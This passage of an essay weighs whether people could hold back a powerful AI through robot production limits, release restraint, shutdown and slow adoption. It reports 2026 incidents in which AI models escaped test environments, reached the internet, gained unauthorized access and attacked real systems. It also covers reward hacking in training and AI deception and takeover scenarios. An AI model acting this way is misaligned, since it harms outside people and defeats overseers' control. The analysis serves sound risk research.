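Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10 percent, gives a median of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about what limits robots. Cotra suspects it is mostly poor control, which better AI could fix, while Lee emphasizes hands, batteries, durability and the cost of repairs. This year's robot tests support Cotra on control, since a newer general model doubled the success rate on the same two-armed robots in two months, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a robot would last for years in a mine.

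Lee's experience as a reporter also makes him cautious. Six years before the conversation, he watched small delivery robots from the company Starship bring people lunch and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

### Robots in 2026

Richards and colleagues doubt that robotics can keep pace with AI, because software can be copied almost instantly. Their doubt still applies to hardware, since every robot has to be manufactured. But when a general AI model controls a robot, the control can now improve as fast as the model does.

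The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year. It reports a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, while South Korea has 1,066, or about one for every nine employees. The number of robots in use grew by 9 percent in 2025. At that rate it would double every eight years and reach 100 million in about 35 years. Most of these robots do one fixed job, so they could not just switch to repairing a power line.

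Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their number is growing faster. The market research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) gives the firm's latest figures, which are more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. The nine-month figure and the 2025 total add up to roughly 50,000 robots.

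Other counts are lower. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 shipments, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. The difference hardly affects a long-term projection, because even a 20 percent error in the starting number equals about a quarter of a doubling.

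More importantly, few of the robots help to run the industries that AI depends on. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, compared with 13 percent for manufacturing and 5 percent for warehouses and logistics. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. The fashion for robot performances could end before robots become useful in factories.

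Binder expects an automated industry to rely mostly on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and mobile machines with arms, rather than on humanoids, because factories without people wouldn't need tools that fit human hands. Humanoids are still a useful example because they could take over many existing jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

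Lee thinks replacing people throughout the economy would take 100 million or a billion robots. Growing from 50,000 robots to 100 million is a 2,000-fold increase, or about 11 doublings. The total time depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Time per doubling | Time to reach 100 million | Production rate at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 11 years | 50 million a year |
| 6 months | 5.5 years | 100 million a year |
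| 3 months | 2.75 years | 200 million a year |

The last column is high because each doubling has to produce as many robots as all the earlier doublings combined. Its figures are for robots that never wear out. If each robot lasted only a year, the slowest pace would require 100 million robots in the final year instead of 50 million. This is why Lee worries about repairs, and why a robot that breaks down every week would be nearly useless no matter how many factories could make it.

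One doubling a year would need no manufacturing breakthrough for the first few years. It would mean making about 400,000 humanoids in 2030, and the research firm IDC (2026) already forecasts more than 510,000 that year. For the doubling to continue after that, many customers would have to find robots useful for ordinary work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. Such a quick payback would create enormous demand, but the calculation assumes that the robot does the job as well as the person.

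Industry would then have to supply those customers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Fifty million a year would take about 100 such plants. The scarcest parts are reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in the estimate needs six, so 50 million robots would need 100 times today's output. Reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips, though, and industry would have 11 years to expand production.

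Doubling the number of robots every three months is much harder. The number would grow 16-fold in a year, so manufacturers would have to make 750,000 robots in the first year. Denain and Rivière calculate that current reducer production could support only about 500,000, even if every suitable reducer went into a humanoid. New factories usually take two years or more to build in the West and at least six to nine months in China. Even in six to nine months, the number of robots would have to grow four- to eightfold, so companies would have to start building factories before the demand for them existed.

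In the wartime cases Denain and Rivière collected, production never doubled as fast as every three months. During the Second World War, US tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and synthetic rubber production about 4.7-fold, doubling about every five and a half months. Sustaining a three-month pace would require building factories in weeks, designing robot joints that don't need scarce parts, and probably having robots do most of the construction.

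Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, but Denain and Rivière think that pace was probably an anomaly, because production started from a tiny number and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. If demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly reach an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. However, they assume that people run the expansion, and their estimates mostly exclude robots that build other robots.

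### Robot factories that build robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if robots could build more robots and the factories to make them. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages, which would overlap in practice.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them in real time, while other systems reorganized whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappeared. Multiplying these three effects gives a 12-fold rise in physical output, which they round to tenfold.

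That figure may be too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers, so the first two gains overlap. These firms may also have better machines, which advice alone can't provide. But this stage needs no new robots, so it could begin while robots are still clumsy. It would give AI systems a great deal of influence over physical work.

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the initial doubling time compares the value factories produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they owned. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as they owned. If AI directed the work, the equipment might be two to four times as productive,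 which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar start with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth would require new factories, which cost more to build quickly, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human office work brings it back to about a year. They trust this method less, and elsewhere in the note they conclude that the first doublings would be "on the order of a few years". The estimates are therefore compatible with one doubling a year or with noticeably slower growth.

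The doublings would then speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Davidson and Hadshar use data from other industries to estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three. The 11 doublings from 50,000 to 100 million would then take

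3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 5.5 years

instead of 11. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, they would take 7.75 years, and if it doubled after each one, about two years. None of these clocks starts until robots can do all the work, which is the point that Cotra and Lee place decades apart.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar note that small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. Flies and rats show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but not that things which do so can also build a power plant. Lee points out that a major scientific review in 2006 found no reliable way to predict whether machines that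 assemble objects atom by atom were feasible, and that today's nanoscale products, computer chips, come from factories that cost billions of dollars.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later and go more slowly than improvements in AI's thinking. Companies can run millions of copies of a new model at once, but they would need years to make millions of robots. Data on physical work is also expensive to collect. If one essential kind of equipment gets cheaper much more slowly than the rest, it could hold up everything else.

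The cost curves are the weakest part of the analysis. Davidson and Hadshar extend them from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, the number they think 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. In their most aggressive version, the number of robots ends up doubling in less than a second. That is impossible, so the curves must become wrong at some point, but we don't know where. The estimate for the first few doublings is more credible because it doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

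The estimate based on factory costs leaves out the mines, roads and power plants that factories need. Binder's calculation includes them. He uses US government tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if machines did all the work and most of the output went into building more machines. Production would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Even making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result. This supports the Forethought estimate, although the two aren't fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest their factory method.

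Binder also considers how growth would begin in today's economy, which has few suitable robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. So even on Binder's optimistic assumptions, an AI that became capable of all human work tomorrow would still need people for years.

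Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a good answer to the claim that growth would stall, but it doesn't show that the industry could run without people. If the remaining task were essential, production would stop when the people died, however many robots there were. The AI would have to keep some people alive to avoid this, but if it controlled 100 million robots, it could probably force those people to work.

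## Points at which people could hold AI back

An AI could command 100 million robots only if people had already built the AI, manufactured the robots and let the AI control them. According to argument B, people could refuse at any of these stages. Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He writes that we can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off, but "the way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one."

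### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of this idea from essays, interviews and books and wrote it out as a formal argument:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to get past several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to
   - build it
   - give up control of the resources it needs
   - automate the whole economy
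   - give it access to weapons of mass destruction
   - shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The argument is attractive because one refusal might be enough. If each checkpoint had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. But the checkpoints could easily fail together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that people never notice the danger, in which case they refuse nothing. The chance that all five fail is then

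0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.225

which is about seven times as high. Adding more checkpoints would barely lower this figure, because they would all depend on people noticing.

An AI might also be able to skip some checkpoints. For example, in Cotra's scenario where an AI takes over but keeps people working, nobody needs to automate the whole economy first.

Pinker relies on people refusing to build the system, but Lee expects that refusal to fail. In Understanding AI, he writes that if superintelligent AI is possible, some systems will have harmful goals, just as every society has some criminals, and that terrorists, foreign governments and bored teenagers will create some of these systems on purpose. Lee therefore thinks it is easier to limit the harm a hostile AI can do than to prevent one from existing, and he proposes keeping people in control of physical assets, a policy he calls "physicalism".

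Lee suggests putting critical machinery on separate networks and giving self-driving cars a manual override so that a passenger can take the wheel. If nobody can secure the cars against hacking, we might have to limit how many are on the road. He wants human operators to keep control of military drones, and he hopes other nuclear powers will follow the United States, which publicly committed in 2022 not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these measures would also protect against human hackers, so they are worth taking even if no AI ever turns against people.

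### Whether the later checkpoints would hold

Unlike Lee, Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence, and they doubt that people could do much after it exists. Their definition of superintelligence includes great skill at planning and persuasion. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, sway the public with convincing messages, and break into military networks without waiting for anyone to grant it access. It would also expect people to try to switch it off, and could prepare by copying itself to many places or by threatening those people.

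This reasoning partly assumes the point Lee disputes, that great intelligence would bring an AI money, accomplices and access. Defining a superintelligence as an excellent persuader doesn't settle how many people it could persuade to commit treason. A brilliant trader still needs an account, a hacker may face defenders who have strong AI too, and a large model's copies need expensive computers whose owners might notice them. Swoboda and colleagues say the system could probably acquire resources "without human assistance", but trading and persuasion both depend on people.

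An AI wouldn't need superhuman powers to become hard to switch off. If it helped to run power grids, banks and communications, switching it off could cause widespread disruption. People could become this dependent on it just because it was useful. A hospital that used an AI to schedule its operations would hesitate to turn it off even if the AI had done nothing to discourage it. Shutdown would still be possible, but people would want more proof of danger before ordering it.

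Dividing the checkpoints into those before and after superintelligence also leaves out the period in between, when AI systems can cause trouble but aren't yet good at avoiding control. People can learn from failures during this period and improve their defenses. Both critics and supporters of the checkpoints argument have to justify their view of whether people would learn enough.

### Recognizing the danger in time

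People could refuse to build a dangerous system only if they recognized the danger beforehand and cooperated to stop everyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. AI models have developed abilities that nobody predicted, and tools for explaining how a model works can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Experts would therefore probably disagree about whether the next system was dangerous, and companies with money at stake would have a reason to play down the risk. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined it. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies are unlikely to act more responsibly when the stakes are higher.

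That inference is plausible but not certain. In 2023 the companies had seen little serious harm from their models and might behave differently after seeing some. Some dangers are also harder to recognize than others. Testers can measure how well a model hacks by giving it hacking tasks, but they have a much harder time finding out whether it would pursue aims of its own if it thought nobody was watching.

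Even a danger that can be measured may be discovered too late to prevent the system from being built. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that wanted to avoid building a model that is good at hacking might have to give up much of that progress, and would have to decide to do so before it had a model to test.

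### Ways of holding back

*Restraint* covers several decisions that differ in how much they prevent:

- *Not building.* A developer never trains the system, so nobody can use, steal or leak it.
- *Not releasing.* The developer trains the system but keeps it inside the company.
- *Releasing to a few.* Selected customers get access, usually after the developer has checked who they are.
- *Limiting permissions.* People use the system but restrict what it can reach. For example, an AI may design an irrigation pump but not pay for the parts.
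- *Barring certain uses.* The system is widely available, but its developer or a government blocks some requests, such as help with a cyberattack.

Developers can combine these measures or move from one to another as they learn more. They did so with GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, the two best-known models they have held back over safety concerns.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019 that it had built GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fairly convincing English. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said it would publish only a much smaller version for now, because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5, just under nine months after the announcement.

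The restriction became much less effective before then. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. We can't tell from this one case whether the caution was unnecessary or the delay gave people time to prepare.

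GPT-2's release was also irreversible. OpenAI published the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who had downloaded them could run the model on their own computer. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer shut the model down.

Anthropic had a stronger reason for caution in April 2026. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security holes in critical infrastructure. Anthropic decided against general release, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". It instead gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Willison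 found the security risks credible and thought the trade-off reasonable.

By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, and the AI Security Institute had found it comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026). The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network. Nobody was defending that network, so the test doesn't show that either model could defeat an alert security team. Still, GPT-5.5's results and public release show that Anthropic alone could not keep this level of skill away from the public for long.

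On June 9, Anthropic itself released a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but sends risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. After about two months, Anthropic had replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what most people could use it for. The limit on who can use the version without this safeguard has lasted longer. The newest version is still available only to vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although the company has admitted about 150 more of them, in over fifteen countries, and now charges about a third of the original price.

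Restricting a model to selected customers works only if the developer selects them well. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said an organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecommunications company and Anthropic had withdrawn the access without being threatened.

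How much time can one cautious developer buy? In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recounts. If rivals improve at that pace and the leading model can handle tasks *L* times as long as theirs, they will catch up with it in about

4.7 × log₂ *L* months

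A developer with a twofold lead can hold back for 4.7 months before others catch up, and one with a 50 percent lead can hold back for less than three. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, so these times may be even shorter. Longer delays would require other developers to hold back too.

A restriction that lasts only a few months can still be valuable, because security holes repaired in that time stay repaired after it ends. But this depends on having a specific job to do and people ready to do it. Nobody yet has an equivalent list of faults to fix for a model that might be misaligned.

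### A shutdown by government order

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. The order took effect immediately and prohibited use by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all users worldwide. Fortune (2026) reports that the company announced the end of the controls on June 30, 18 days after they began.

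This is good evidence that people can shut down a widely available AI model today. The shutdown worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, which would not have been true of GPT-2. The circumstances also made it relatively easy. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and officials had a legal tool they had used for other technologies. They would face a harder decision if a model had been running much of the economy for years and they had only a suspicion about its aims.

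### Valuable technologies that people left alone

People have sometimes held back for much longer than 18 days or nine months. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the common belief that nobody can stop valuable technologies, and lists many that people have delayed or avoided. Scientists have not pursued human cloning, and very few have tried to alter the genes of future children, although a country might gain an advantage from it. For about three decades, US regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year.

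AI Impacts later studied more closely what it calls technological temptations, cases where people had a strong incentive to use a technology but hesitated. Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These are counterexamples to the claim that people always build whatever would benefit them.

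Past restraint over other technologies is weaker evidence that people would refuse to build dangerous AI, partly because much of it was local. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, while France came to get most of its electricity from them. France's choice did little to make Americans less safe. But if one country built a misaligned superintelligence, refusing to build one might not protect the others.

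A rule against building superintelligence might have to work every time, whereas rules against other technologies could survive an occasional violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison. The norm against editing children's genes recovered because he had affected only a few people.

The incentives also differ between vaccine trials and AI. Regulators and ethics committees would have been blamed for any volunteer who died in a faster vaccine trial, while the people who would have benefited were scattered among the public and mostly didn't know it. With AI, the companies that decide whether to release a model also collect the revenue.

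The comparison works better for physical infrastructure. A nuclear reactor is hard to hide, and so is a data center large enough to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time), so inspectors could check whether anyone was breaking an agreement not to build one. They would have much more trouble finding every copy of an existing model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

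Genetic engineering may be the closest parallel. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they did not know whether the results would be dangerous. Researchers generally complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules in February 1975. The biologists recognized a possible danger before it hurt anyone and cooperated to avoid it, as Swoboda and colleagues say AI developers would have to do. But the field was small, the experiments had little commercial value yet, and the pause lasted about seven months.

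Grace's list also doesn't give us a success rate, because it includes only cases in which people held back and omits those in which they worried about a technology and built it anyway. We can conclude that long restraint is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Why an unreleased model is not an idle one

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it, which is called *internal deployment*. This use can have effects far beyond the company. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch, it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Mathematicians outside OpenAI had to deal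 with the results of a system they could not use or examine.

Models can also help build their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and versions of Claude already on sale may have done some of the work. Even so, it illustrates why withholding a model from release may do little to slow development of the next one. Development could even speed up, since computers that aren't serving customers are available for research.

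The five checkpoints don't capture internal deployment well. A model used inside its developer's offices may have access to valuable code, powerful computers and the training of later models before anyone outside knows it exists. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can't report faults in a system they have never seen. But the developer's staff know the model better than anyone, can record everything it does, and can pause it without interrupting service to customers. Internal deployment is safer than release if the staff watch the model closely.

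### When AI systems went beyond their limits

In 2026, developers did not always watch their models closely. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. These Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, and one was an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

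The AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests of Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

These incidents count against B1, the premise that an AI has only the access people give it. OpenAI's models took access that nobody had given them. Claude received access once by mistake and once by deliberate decision, and both times used it in ways the testers had not intended. A company that wants to limit an AI's access therefore has to secure its computers, set them up correctly, and predict what the AI will do with the access it still has.

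A checkpoint can also fail because nobody is watching it. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of its test records after the tests, and it found the July incidents because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. Governments may find out even later. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September.

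None of this resembled an attempt to seize power. Anthropic's testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking and asked it to hack as part of the tests. In a separate assessment, Anthropic found that the models had kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, had not coordinated with other AI agents, and had never concealed evidence. In some cases they had tried to stop. Part of the problem was that testers had wrongly told Claude it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to think real systems were simulated.

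That confusion doesn't fully explain the attacks. When researchers edited a record of the test to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked the systems, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. An AI that will damage other people's computers to finish a small task is dangerous even if it has no plan to take over the world.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on what data it could access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the effects were minimal. The report also covers Claude's everyday use inside Anthropic, so the problem isn't confined to tests that ask a model to hack.

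### What developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces part of the problem to training. Models learn from tasks that reward success, and some tasks accidentally reward cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent for problems. Some flawed tasks remained in use because human reviewers, who had the opportunity to intervene that the checkpoints argument describes, dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

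To test whether flawed training tasks could cause serious misbehavior, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce such behavior, although Anthropic doesn't think it is the only cause.

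After the July incidents, the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks and built a monitor that can block an attempt to leave a test environment, end the task and alert a person. Partners that test models without the usual safeguards must now commit to checking that the environment is sealed, telling the model what is off limits, and watching it in real time. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. The AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

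Most of the suspended training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training and have slowed some releases or offered new models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping".

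## Economic reasons for slow adoption

Even if developers keep building more capable models, other companies may not use them for much that matters. A hospital or factory may leave a capable AI unused because its mistakes are expensive, it creates legal trouble, or it doesn't fit the way people already work. This version of argument B has an advantage over the checkpoints argument because people only have to notice that they would lose money, rather than recognize a danger in time.

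### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed this argument furthest. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. The delay comes from *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first working version into ordinary use. They divide the process into stages, which Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate with examples:

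1. *Invention.* Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. *Innovation.* Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with a built-in model.
3. *Early adoption.* People start using the products, for example to create simple apps.
4. *Adaptation.* Organizations, habits and laws change to make full use of the technology.

Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention doesn't remove the delays at the other three. Many readers warmed to Narayanan and Kapoor's view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In September 2025, the two published a companion guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to tell these readers that they may have misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. This makes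 the thesis hard to test with benchmarks, but we can test it by watching how quickly people hand important work to AI.

The essay mostly avoids the word "intelligence" because Narayanan and Kapoor think it encourages us to compare AI with an unaided human brain. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. A very capable AI would therefore compete with people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines will beat such people at tasks where speed decides the result, such as chess, but expect few real tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

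In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, which comes close to contradicting the prediction about persuasion. But people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test on those grounds. The experiments still cast doubt on the broader idea that skilled people are near the limit of what is possible.

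Narayanan and Kapoor also explain how people could stay in control without approving everything an AI does. If somebody had to approve each decision, they write, the firm would lose most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer would start approving everything without looking, or the firm would lose to a less careful competitor. They expect firms to audit and monitor their systems instead, and they think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. They also expect organizations to trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. For example, if a robot stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they considered letting it run a company.

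This kind of trial period would catch an AI that misunderstands instructions, but it is less likely to catch one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI to help detect it. The blogger Scott Alexander and co-authors reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. They think control methods are valuable while AI is close to human ability but will fail against systems far beyond it.

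### How factories adopted electricity

The essay's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s, nearly 40 years later. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories.

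Factories were slow to adopt electric motors because they had to change more than the source of power. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor kept the shaft, the belts and the layout, so they gained little. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and it also changed how owners hired, trained and supervised their workers. An owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to tear it down.

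Many companies now use AI the way factory owners first used electricity, without reorganizing their work around it. For example, an insurer might use a model to write letters faster, even though each letter still waits a week for a signature. Unlike an electric motor, however, a capable AI could plan much of a company's reorganization. New companies can also organize themselves around AI from the start. The comparison with electricity is closer for robots, because someone still has to build a new factory even if the plan for it is perfect.

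### Why a firm might leave a capable system unused

Some errors are hard to catch before a system is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" were ones doctors already suspected. Hospitals that know about this failure will want a long trial before they rely on a similar tool.

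Patients can also sue a doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot, and Narayanan and Kapoor's guide counts malpractice liability among the reasons that doctors are unlikely to hand their decisions to AI. Insurance can make the problem worse. Insurers normally set their prices using past claims, and a new AI system has few. They also rely on their customers' accidents being mostly independent, but a fault in a popular model could cause thousands of firms to make claims at once. An insurer may therefore charge a high price or refuse to cover the system, and many firms can't operate without insurance.

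Regulators also slow adoption, especially where mistakes can kill. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. The guide also cites air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious. Better AI can't remove these delays by itself, because the main obstacles are institutional.

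Most jobs also include tasks that are much harder to automate than the main one. The essay quotes the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who secure their loads, keep food at the right temperature, inspect and repair the truck, deal with paperwork and talk to customers. A company that automated only the highway driving would still need somebody to do all this. Much of what experienced workers know isn't written down, so each firm may have to teach it to an AI system separately.

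### A robot that costs less per task but more overall

A system's mistakes can make it more expensive than a worker, even when it costs less to run. Suppose a company sells irrigation pumps and packs boxes of spare parts for farmers. A worker who costs $30 an hour takes 12 minutes to pack a box, so the labor costs $6. A robot can do it for $1.50, including the machine, its upkeep and the computing.

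The worker packs the wrong part in one box out of 200, and the robot in one out of 20. Each wrong box that reaches a farmer costs the company $200, because it has to send a replacement by courier and pay compensation for the days without water. The company could have someone open the robot's boxes and compare each part with the order. This takes eight minutes per box, costs $4, and catches four out of five mistakes, which a worker then corrects for $6 each.

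| Method | Packing | Checking | Mistakes | Total per box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worker | $6.00 | | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| Robot without checks | $1.50 | | $10.00 | $11.50 |
| Robot with checks | $1.50 | $4.00 | $2.24 | $7.74 |

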